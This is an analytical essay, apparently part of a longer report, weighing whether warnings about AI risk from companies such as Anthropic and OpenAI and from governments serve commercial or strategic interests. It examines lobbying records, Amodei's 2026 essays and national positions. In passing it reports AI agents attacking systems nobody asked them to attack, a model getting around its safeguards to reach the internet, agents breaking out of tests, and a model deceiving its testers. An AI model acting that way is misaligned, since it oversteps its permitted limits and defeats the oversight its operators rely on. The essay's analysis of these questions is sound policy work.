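On 15 August, Amodei replied at length to Baker's podcast appearance. He rejected the choice between concentrating AI in a few companies through regulation and distributing it widely without regulation. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, just as courts protect weak people better than mobs do. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. His main example was SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported. According to 404 Media, the law requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their safety protocols. Amodei added that the federal tests Anthropic wants would be stricter for frontier models than for others. He also read the July letter on pacing as a plan to restrain only the very best models while the rest catch up.

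The complaint about start-ups has a good answer. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue don't have to publish a safety protocol, and larger ones can easily afford to. But Anthropic has more reason to fear OpenAI, Google and the makers of cheap open models than start-ups that small.

The part of Amodei's reply that bears on competition with OpenAI and Google is his plan to restrain only the leaders. Such a rule would reduce Anthropic's lead whenever it was ahead, which a company seeking protection from competitors would not want. However, Amodei was careful to call it Anthropic's "preferred implementation", and the letter's other signatories may prefer one that suits them better. He also supports Hassabis's idea of a body like FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Stoller's objection that the companies want to write their own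 rules seems fair to this proposal.

In his July statement, Amodei says that Anthropic has never asked for a ban on open models, and he acknowledges that a ban would protect American companies from competition. He wants governments to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and to exempt weaker ones. Even so, Anthropic was the only frontier company that declined to sign a letter led by Nvidia's chief executive against restrictions on open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed it, although they too depend on selling access to closed models. That shared business interest can't explain why only Anthropic refused. Anthropic may have been more worried than the others, or the others may have had their own reasons to look friendly to open models.

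Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, takes a view between Amodei's and the cynics'. He thinks the belief in AI risk is sincere and the proposals are self-serving. People often combine the two, as when a landlord who is terrified of fire honestly favours whichever fire code his building already meets.

Karpf's view would also explain why some critics find Anthropic's proposals too weak. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that Amodei's plan to begin with transparency and add binding rules later is far too slow if the danger is as close as he says. In October 2026 Anthropic was reportedly offering lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model only in extreme cases. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) calls the bill "a bad joke" and reports that a model would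 have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A law that seldom blocked a model would do little to protect Anthropic from competitors, but it could still serve the company by making a stricter law seem unnecessary.

This middle position is hard to refute, which is its weakness. Companies rarely propose rules that would ruin them, so nearly anything they propose will look self-serving to somebody. The position also barely reduces the warnings' value as evidence, because a person can be right about a danger and propose the wrong law.

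### How the interest could reach outsiders

A professor in Lyon gains nothing when Anthropic's competitors fail, so the companies' interest in regulation can explain worry outside the companies only if something connects the two. One possible connection is payment, which economists have at least considered. Yandle's reading list includes J. F. Shogren's 1990 article "The Optimal Subsidization of Baptists by Bootleggers".

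Past employment is the easiest connection to check. Hinton worked for Google until 2023, and Christiano and Kokotajlo worked for OpenAI. Former employees may keep their old colleagues' habits of thought, and they may know things that outsiders don't. But they lose their financial stake in the company when they leave, unless they keep some of its stock. Kokotajlo and Coxon have also attacked their former employers, which suggests they aren't trying to serve them. A company could still benefit from such attacks, just as bootleggers could benefit from alcohol bans supported by Baptists who disapproved of them.

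An outsider who owns stock in a frontier company benefits when a protective rule raises its value, but usually not by much. If a former employee has $2 million in shares, a law that raises their value by 5% would earn him $100,000. If his warning raises the chance of that law by one in a thousand, it is worth $100 to him. For a founder with $10 billion in shares, the same warning would be worth $500,000. Shares are therefore a much stronger reason to suspect a founder of calculated lying than to suspect a former employee of it. They could still make the former employee a little too ready to believe in his old company's importance, because a financial interest can bias people even if they never calculate what it is worth.

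Companies also pay for academic research, and a company that wanted regulation could fund professors who were already worried. Those professors would then have more students and publish more papers, but the money would not have changed their minds. If the money did change minds, professors with company grants should be more worried than similar professors without them, and should have become more worried after the grants arrived. The large surveys don't settle this, because an academic with no company affiliation can still hold a company grant. But grants would have to be very common to account for hundreds of anonymous answers. The London survey also did not find more alarm in industry than in universities, as it should have if alarm spread outwards from companies.

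Few universities have enough computing power to study frontier models on their own, so many academics depend on companies for chips or early access to models. This gives academics a reason to please the companies, but it's not clear that alarming results would do so. A company looking for customers wants its models to seem safe, while one seeking a licensing law might want them to seem dangerous. Dependence probably makes researchers reluctant to criticise the company that helps them, but has a less predictable effect on what they say about AI in general.

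Frontier companies' interest in protective rules most plausibly influences other people's concern about AI risk through the evidence the companies publish, because this requires neither money nor bad faith. When a company announces that one of its models deceived its testers, professors and politicians repeat the story. If a hundred of them cite the same experiment, their agreement is only as reliable as that experiment, and the company decided which results to publish. This objection doesn't apply to outsiders who repeat the experiment themselves or rely on arguments that don't depend on it.

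However, the general arguments did not come from today's companies. Before 2012, Krueger already knew the argument that AI systems would seek power. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic recruited most of its early staff from the AI safety community, so at least in Anthropic's case, people who already feared AI founded and joined the company that now stands to profit from that fear.

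Outsiders can also reach conclusions that suit the companies without any visible help from them. Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher in Hong Kong and a law professor in Houston, argue that the public may be better off if AI companies have some power over their market. Their listed affiliations are with universities and AI safety organisations, including the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. If anything besides their own reasoning led them to this conclusion, the safety community is a more likely influence than a company.

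A company can easily choose which outsiders to promote. Anthropic could quote Hinton to a senator without having paid him, and it would have no reason to quote the people who protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares went on sale.

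## What the companies' record shows

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both talked about the danger of superintelligence before either had a frontier AI company to protect. Some critics think Anthropic and OpenAI play up the danger to keep out competitors, advertise their models or distract the public. These critics have to explain those early statements, as well as what the two companies have lobbied for since.

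### Warnings that came before the companies

On 27 October 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, met three outsiders to discuss its strategy. One was Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford (MIRI 2014). Another was Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, opens with Karnofsky explaining that the three visitors often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy. Amodei was critical of MIRI, but he cared enough about AI risk to argue over how to reduce it eight years before he co-founded Anthropic.

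Alexander cites this conversation against the cynics, along with what Amodei did in 2017 as an ordinary employee of OpenAI. Amodei said on a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped AI companies would cooperate instead of neglecting safety in an arms race. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder, kept asking how they would raise more money and win.

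Doctorow's theory that AI companies want a slowdown to escape competition fits this episode badly. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with almost nothing to sell, so Amodei can't have wanted cooperation in order to protect its profits. Brockman was thinking about how to beat competitors, and he saw no advantage in the idea.

Amodei's early views are still poor evidence that people reached the same conclusions independently, even if Anthropic's profits had nothing to do with those views. MIRI described all three visitors as members of the effective altruism community, and Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder.

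Altman's warnings about AI predate OpenAI by less than a year. In February 2015, while running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. That June he told an interviewer that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, also reports his suggestion that President Obama commit $100 billion to safety research.

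Altman followed his February post with another, which *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence* reproduces. In it he called on governments to regulate the technology and thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and MIRI's director for reading drafts. The future heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had therefore talked to each other about the danger before either led an AI company, so their early warnings are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

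Altman helped to found OpenAI in December 2015 and may already have been planning something like it when he wrote. A reputation for taking the danger seriously would have helped him recruit worried researchers, and Amodei joined the following year. The dates therefore rule out a motive less clearly for Altman than for Amodei. They are still evidence against a wish to protect a market, because neither man had a share of one at the time.

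### Which company heads warn

In 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely compiled what technology executives had said about human extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all warned of it. Most heads of much larger companies had dismissed the idea or avoided it, with Elon Musk the main exception. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought them overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

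If talk of extinction helped sell AI, it would have been very cheap advertising, yet most of these executives didn't use it. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic, so both would also have gained from a regulatory moat around the company they had backed. The moat explanation fits Meta and Nvidia better, because such rules threatened Meta's open models and Nvidia wanted as many customers for its chips as possible.

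Selection could also explain much of the difference. People who founded companies to build AGI, years before it looked likely, already expected AI to become enormously powerful. Nadella had risen through Microsoft, a software company, and did not need unusual beliefs about AI to get his job.

By the autumn of 2026 more of these executives agreed with Amodei. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Altman, Musk, Nadella and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's September essay on slowing AI within hours of its publication, while Huang dissented. Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the employees' letter in July. Nadella changed his public position after AI agents had begun breaking into other companies' systems, and Microsoft had a stake in OpenAI both before and after that change. His support for a slower pace doesn't show that he now expects extinction.

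### What the companies lobbied for

Company heads can give frightening interviews without committing to anything, so their response to an actual bill is better evidence of their motives. Much of the argument in America has been about federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws.

| Date | Rule | What the companies said or sought |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | EU AI Act | OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not in itself a high-risk system |
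| May 2023 | Federal licensing | Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable models |
| May 2023 | EU AI Act | Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, then withdrew the remark |
| August 2024 | California's SB 1047, which required safety plans for models that cost over $100 million to train | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs; Musk supported it |
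| March 2025 | Federal pre-emption | OpenAI asked the White House to protect companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government |
| May 2025 | Federal licensing | Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for American leadership |
| June 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws | Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times* |
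| August–September 2025 | California's SB 53, a transparency law | OpenAI asked California to accept companies' federal or European commitments instead; Anthropic endorsed the bill |
| 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, another transparency law | Anthropic supported it |
| June 2026 | Federal testing law | Anthropic published a proposal that would let the government block dangerous models |
| November 2026 | Federal AI law and pre-emption | Amodei proposed stricter rules, and opposed broad pre-emption |
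| November 2026 | Three bills in Congress to tighten controls on chip exports | Amodei supported them |

OpenAI asked for licensing when no licensing bill existed, then opposed or tried to soften the rules that legislators wrote. A company that wanted regulation to protect it from competitors should have supported those rules. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even though the bill could have given it an advantage over Meta, a large competitor. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, which was much harder for Meta because its models were open-weight.

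By May 2025, Altman was arguing against the federal approval he had seemed to request two years earlier. This is evidence against a reply that critics might make, that OpenAI wanted federal rules to shield it from competitors and only disliked having to follow a different law in every state. The company's letter against SB 1047 did say that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. But over those years, OpenAI appears to have found it useful to sound responsible and to have disliked being regulated.

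Anthropic has been more consistent, though it too has asked legislators for weaker rules. In July 2024 it asked California to remove from SB 1047 a new state agency and penalties for companies whose models had not yet caused harm. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls having "mixed feelings" about the bill. He argues that nobody then knew what form the dangers would take, and that rules written too early can make companies work hard on precautions that turn out not to matter. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. A company that feared AI might make this argument sincerely, but a company that only wanted to protect itself from lawsuits might make it too.

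Supporting SB 53 and the RAISE Act was easier for Anthropic because it already published its safety policy. Lawfare notes that the RAISE Act has the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53, and that start-ups dispute whether the threshold spares them the burden.

Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, helped to fund a political group that campaigned against the sponsor of the RAISE Act, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours AI regulation. If both companies had expected to profit from regulation that kept out competitors, there would have been little reason to fund opposing sides.

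### Amodei's three essays of 2026

In June 2026 Amodei argued that publishing information was no longer enough, and that America should regulate frontier models as it regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Companies would have to protect their model weights from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

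By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He suggested that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

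*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turns part of this plan into five principles for a federal law. Parekh lists them as risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, compulsory testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and thresholds that would stop a model whose safety had not kept up with its abilities.

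| Proposal | Who would bear the cost | Was Anthropic bound before its rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests, with government power to block a model (June, extended in November) | Every developer of very large models | Partly, since the nonprofit METR began assessing it in the autumn |
| Protection of model weights (June) | Frontier companies, and above all developers who publish their weights | No, though it already kept its weights private |
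| Prompt reports of serious incidents (June) | Companies that have the most incidents | No |
| Evaluators inside each company (September) | Frontier companies, which would lose some secrecy | Yes |
| Agreed limits on pace among democracies (September) | Mainly the leading companies | No |
| Agreement with authoritarian states (September) | Frontier companies everywhere | No |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next (November) | Companies whose research depends most on their own newest models | Partly, for 14 days |
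| Thresholds that stop a model when safety lags (November) | Companies with weaker safety work | Partly, through a delay to its own next model |

Protecting weights is the item that looks most like a barrier to competitors. If it applied to every very large model, it would amount to a ban on open models, which Amodei said in July he had never asked for, so he may intend an exception. The safety threshold would also suit Anthropic, which has recruited safety researchers since it began and could probably meet such a standard at lower cost than a newcomer.

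The speed limit would be more of a burden to Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If the company lost all of that help for 14 days, it would lose about seven days of progress. The real loss would be smaller, because its researchers could keep using the previous model. On the same assumption, Anthropic would lose at most 30 to 45 days of progress on each new model if it had to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has therefore tried out its proposal in a form that slows its progress very little.

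Anthropic probably gave up more with its other voluntary steps. It delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's comment that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improving AI for a leap in its Gemini models' abilities, and Google had no obligation to wait for Anthropic.

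A company can give a noble reason for a delay that it needed anyway. Amodei says that no security incident caused Anthropic's delay, but outsiders have little means of checking. He also calls the steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them if they became too expensive. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and gained access to the internet. Anthropic's main American competitor had therefore already lost some time when Anthropic slowed down.

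Some of Amodei's own words support his critics. He wrote in September that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and preparing to sell shares. The head of a leading company may sincerely think that all the companies are moving dangerously fast, but his company also loses less than its rivals if they all agree to slow down.

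Amodei's position on pre-emption and liability is harder to explain as self-interest. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says that companies which obey it should still be liable when their carelessness causes harm (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). A company that wanted regulation for its own protection would probably ask for the two things he rejects, a single national rule and a defence in court. He could be rejecting them because he expects the requests to fail, but OpenAI thought pre-emption was worth asking for in 2025.

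Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points but thinks Anthropic's standard of safety is still "woefully inadequate". Nolan reports that days before the share sale, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. So Amodei's proposals are much weaker than some people frightened of AI want, but stricter than a company would need if it only wanted to look responsible.

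### Altman's changes of tone

Altman has changed his message more than Amodei has. In May 2023 he signed the statement on extinction and asked senators for a licensing agency. In an interview that November he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His essay *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, did not mention extinction, and the only drawback it named was disruption to the labour market. OpenAI grew enormously over this period and needed more and more money from investors.

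The timing suggests that he or his advisers thought alarm was bad for business, as does the timing of his later change of message on job losses. It also suggests that he adjusts what he says to his audience, which makes his reassurances as unreliable as his warnings. He may instead have become less worried as ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people without a catastrophe, although that was weak evidence about superintelligence, the danger he had written about in 2015.

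In 2026 he again said he was alarmed. On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026), in which Altman and Brockman wrote that AI companies should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want the companies to agree on these limits and to require safeguards before each step up. Altman added on X that the limits could rise over time. Brockman was now proposing cooperation, though according to Hedley he had not seen in 2017 how it would help OpenAI to win.

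Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, treats the announcement as a joke because Altman runs one of the companies that could slow down. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI had delayed training in September. But a limit on superintelligence would not stop OpenAI from selling the models it already had. In the same essay, Altman and Brockman also call it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI.

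Altman's renewed alarm has at least two plausible causes, both from the same year. OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems and evaded its safeguards, which gave him good reason to worry. Anthropic had also overtaken OpenAI, and a company that has fallen behind gains more than the leader from a limit on how far any company can advance. If Altman had called for limits while OpenAI was comfortably ahead, we could have put more weight on the incidents as the explanation.

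### Whether warnings raise the share price

Anthropic's employees gave their starkest warnings in September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown the same month, and the company sold shares in November. The marketing theory would predict this order. But AI agents had broken out of their tests that summer, and the company had been preparing the sale for months, so the warnings and the sale would probably have come close together even if neither had influenced the other.

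The sale gives the marketing theory little support. After the first day of trading, the company was worth a little over $1.3 trillion instead of the expected $2 trillion, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. If two months of talk about extinction raised the price, something else lowered it by more. A scandal at Nvidia had unsettled investors, and voters had just elected many opponents of data centres, so either may have contributed. American share indexes were also at a seven-month low that day, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The shares still closed at just over $97, above the offer price of $83.

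Anthropic's shares rose 7% to 8% in early trading on 30 November after Amodei announced the delay to the next model. A 7% rise is worth about $90 billion, far more than six weeks of revenue. If safety announcements reliably had this effect, Anthropic would have a very large incentive to make them.

But one morning's rise can't establish that. The shares had fallen below $83 the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Nolan reports that the company had not confirmed them and that some experts thought them overblown. Investors who believed the rumours might have bought shares because the company seemed to have a remarkable new model. That would be evidence that dangerous abilities attract investors, but not that warnings do. Other investors may have liked the delay because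 it made an expensive accident less likely.

A proper test would compare how the share price moved after many warnings with how it moved on ordinary days, subtract the movement of the whole market, and leave out days with other important news about the company. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks, so nobody could have done this yet. There is no good evidence yet that talk of danger raises or lowers an AI company's value. Anthropic also had a more direct way to impress investors. According to Karpf, it was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

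### How well the three accounts fit

The moat account explains some details of what Anthropic asks for, especially secret weights, but it doesn't explain well why the company's founders were worried in the first place. It fails for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, when the company opposed the kind of law that a moat requires. Its defenders' best reply is Karpf's view that the fear is sincere and the proposals are self-serving. That view is a reason to doubt the proposals, but it gives little reason to doubt the danger.

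Advertising better explains OpenAI's behaviour in 2023, when Altman's warnings brought him the attention of governments and committed him to almost nothing. It does not easily explain his later optimism. A defender could reply that mystery helps sell a new product and reassurance helps sell a familiar one, so a good marketer would have changed the message when Altman did. But if the theory fits alarm and calm equally well, neither is evidence for it.

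The content of the warnings is better evidence of motive. An advertiser who wanted to exploit fear would choose dangers that make the product look powerful. Some of Amodei's warnings do this. In June he wrote that one of Anthropic's models had shown AI to be a tool of "global and national strategic consequence". Others are embarrassing. In September he admitted that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic, which won't appeal to a bank deciding whether to let AI agents into its systems. Pausing the release of new models also leaves a company with less to advertise, although a product supposedly too dangerous to sell can become more desirable.

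The distraction account fits the companies' record worst. Only one of the five policy areas in Amodei's June essay is about the safety of AI itself. He also writes at length about lost jobs, government surveillance and autonomous weapons, and suggests that taxes on AI companies or on investment gains could pay for a basic income. A company trying to distract people from unemployment would not publish that. In 2024 Altman mentioned the labour market and left out extinction, which is the reverse of what the account predicts.

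A defender of the account can still point to harms Amodei leaves out. Alexander gives plagiarism and water use as examples of what the companies supposedly want to hide, and the June essay mentions neither. Amodei also calls public hostility to data centres "largely a symbol or outlet" for wider economic fears, which someone who lives beside one might find dismissive. But he also says that AI companies should pay for any rise in electricity prices they cause, and that Anthropic has promised to do so.

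## National strategic goals

In the September essay that called for a slowdown, Amodei also urged the American government to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Two days later China's commerce ministry described the essay as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). On this theory the motive belongs to a whole country, whose officials and scientists say AI is dangerous because the state gains if people believe it.

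### What a state could gain

A state could gain from alarm in four ways, and each would lead its officials to ask for different things.

| Aim | Who would have it | What its officials would ask for | Danger they would stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow a rival that leads | Countries that are behind | A pause or speed limit that binds the leader | Loss of control, which is a reason for the leader itself to stop |
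| Justify export controls and secrecy | The leader | Limits on what foreigners can buy or read, and few limits at home | Misuse by enemies |
| Win standing as host or rule-maker | Middle-sized countries with good scientists and diplomats | Summits, institutes and international bodies | Whatever brings most governments to the table |
| Gain a say over technology made elsewhere | Countries that import their AI | Shared rules, and access to foreign models for testing | Accidents and misuse that cross borders |

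Three of these aims suit countries that are behind in AI. If strategy drives what governments say, those countries should favour restraint, and the leader should resist it unless it applies to foreigners. A government's position should also change when its country catches up or falls back, and stay much the same when a new party wins an election. America leads in AI, China is some months behind, and Britain, France and Canada are much further back.

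### Britain, France and Canada

Britain in 2023 is the best example of a state seeking international standing through AI safety. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. In an October speech he warned that, in the most unlikely and extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. A week later he hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including America and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

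Sunak gained a place for Britain between Washington and Beijing, and gave up little for it. He founded an AI Safety Institute to test models, but said in the same October speech that Britain would not rush to regulate. He also told people not to lose sleep over the risk, which suggests he was not trying to frighten them as much as possible.

Britain was no closer to leading in AI when his Labour successors took over, yet they changed the message. In February 2025 they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and refused to sign the declaration at the next big summit, in Paris. They were still worried about some dangers, and complained that the Paris text dealt too weakly with national security. By September 2026 Britain's foreign secretary was telling the UN Security Council that people would get AI's huge benefits only if proper regulation was in place, according to the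 Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

France has changed its tone even more. Weeks after Bletchley, it joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding European rules for general-purpose models. It had a promising AI company, Mistral, to protect. At the Paris summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI. But in September 2026 France called the Security Council meeting at which Britain spoke, and its foreign minister said there that AI's abilities must not grow faster than people's capacity to understand and control them. A wish for standing could explain why France likes to host such meetings, but not why it celebrated AI at the first and warned about it at the second. Between the two meetings, AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, which is a simpler reason for the change.

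Canada had an obvious claim to standing in AI, because Hinton and Bengio did much of their work there. In April 2024 its government announced a C$2.4 billion AI package, with C$50 million, or about 2%, for a safety institute and most of the rest for computing power. A year later its new AI minister said Canada should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. So Canada has mostly behaved like a country that wants to catch up, and it has made little use of Hinton and Bengio, who could have helped it argue for restraint.

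### China and the United States

China has often called for AI to stay under human control. When the Security Council first debated AI in 2023, China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse" (Zhang, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, Global Times, 2026). President Xi said at the White House on 24 September 2026 that AI must be "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. The theory predicts this pattern, in which the follower asks for limits and the leader refuses.

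China's more detailed demands suggest that slowing America is not its main aim. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should be free to choose their own AI, and criticised attempts to build exclusive technological blocs. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he also called for more open-source AI and invited countries to join a world AI organisation China had set up in Shanghai. Open models and easier trade would help China catch up without holding America back. The Shanghai body gives China standing as a rule-maker, much as the Bletchley summit did for Britain.

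A state that mainly wanted to slow the leader should also have welcomed Amodei's essay, or at least the part about American companies. Instead, China's foreign ministry called it fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). His demand for chip controls explains much of the hostility, but Chinese officials could have supported the slowdown while opposing the controls, and they seem not to have tried. Other Chinese authorities published the third version of a national AI safety framework on the day the ministry replied, so they evidently still took the risk seriously.

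Chinese commentators have explained American alarm about AI as strategy. *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the state-backed *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, pointed out that Amodei admits a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation while he openly seeks a bigger American lead. This criticism is fair, since Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger for the United States and the world", and an American government that followed his advice would gain an advantage whether or not AI is dangerous.

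Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes experts who think that the Americans who want to slow AI and those who refuse to stop it both aim to contain China. If that aim could explain either position, neither position is evidence of it. Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, suggests that such theories appeal because political analysts in Beijing study balance sheets and opinion polls to learn why Americans act as they do, and often miss their sincere convictions and disagreements. When she told a well-travelled Chinese acquaintance that Amodei believes democracies should dominate AI because it will be so powerful, he could hardly believe that Amodei had no other motive.

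The dates don't fit well with the theory that the United States invented the danger of AI to justify export controls. The Biden administration announced sweeping controls on AI chips in October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when hardly any voters were thinking about extinction. Officials cited weapons and military supercomputers, and didn't need the risk of extinction to justify the policy. Warnings about extinction may have helped them defend and tighten the controls later.

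America's position also depends heavily on who is president. In 2023 it was the clear leader in AI, yet Joe Biden ordered companies to report safety tests of their largest models, and his government signed the Bletchley declaration. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In Paris the next month his vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. America was still the leader when its policy changed, so its place in the race cannot explain the change. In December 2025 Trump also said that Nvidia could sell China a chip that earlier rules had barred. Defenders of the strategic theory can point out that the president who worried less about AI was more willing to sell AI chips to a rival, which suggests that alarm and export controls go together. But people who sincerely think a technology is dangerous also tend to want fewer rivals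 to have it.

On 14 September 2026, a few days after Coxon's resignation, Trump announced that he was breaking "another Hoax", the claim that AI was going to take over and destroy the world. According to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that America could not afford to lose the race with China. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, writes that Trump has come to see the AI boom, with its data centres and rising share prices, as his own. His reassurance is what one would expect from a leader with these strategic interests, and they are at least as good a reason to discount it as any state's interests are to discount its warnings.

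His government moved away from that position twelve days later, when it agreed with China on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In October a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, met for the first time. It commissioned a report on risks from cyberattacks, biology and the control of models, and asked for a way to record incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). But at the Security Council, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had still refused to treat rapid progress as a reason to pause.

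Russia is behind all these countries except perhaps Canada, so if strategy drove its position, it should have favoured international limits. Its delegate told the same meeting that people must control AI, but that each state should decide how. That approach would give Russia little say over American technology. Strategy explains some of what governments do, especially when they host summits, but it is a poor guide to which of them will favour restraint.

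### From a government to a scientist

A state's aim, however clear, can explain what scientists say only if the state has some way to influence them. It could pay them, appoint them, honour them, appeal to their patriotism or censor them.

Canada paid for much of the early work on deep learning. From 2004 a research institute that gets much of its money from government backed a programme on neural networks led by Hinton, and in 2017 Canada launched a national AI strategy that supported his institute in Toronto and Bengio's in Montreal. This funding rewarded both men for making AI work, so it should have made them more optimistic about it. Governments have funded safety research on a larger scale only since 2023. That money may attract young researchers who are already worried, or persuade some who aren't, but it came too late to have caused Hinton's or Bengio's concern.

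Governments have also tended to appoint people who had already warned about AI risk. Ian Hogarth, an investor, published an essay in April 2023 about the need to slow the race to "God-like AI", and two months later Britain chose him to lead the team that became its safety institute. Bengio signed the pause letter that March, and Britain asked him in November to lead an international report on AI safety. By 2026 he was co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI. An expert with an official post gets invited to speak far more often than an equally good expert without one, so a few appointments can make a view seem more common than it is. People who hope for such a post can also see which opinions have led to one.

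China's appointees are closer to the state. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, advises China's cabinet and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, wrote in the state newspaper *China Daily* in 2022 against "the building of exclusive groups", and Fu made nearly the same complaint at the UN four years later. When either man talks about how the world should govern AI, it is hard to tell his own opinion from his government's. However, Zeng also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which he didn't need to do to support the government's complaint about exclusive groups.

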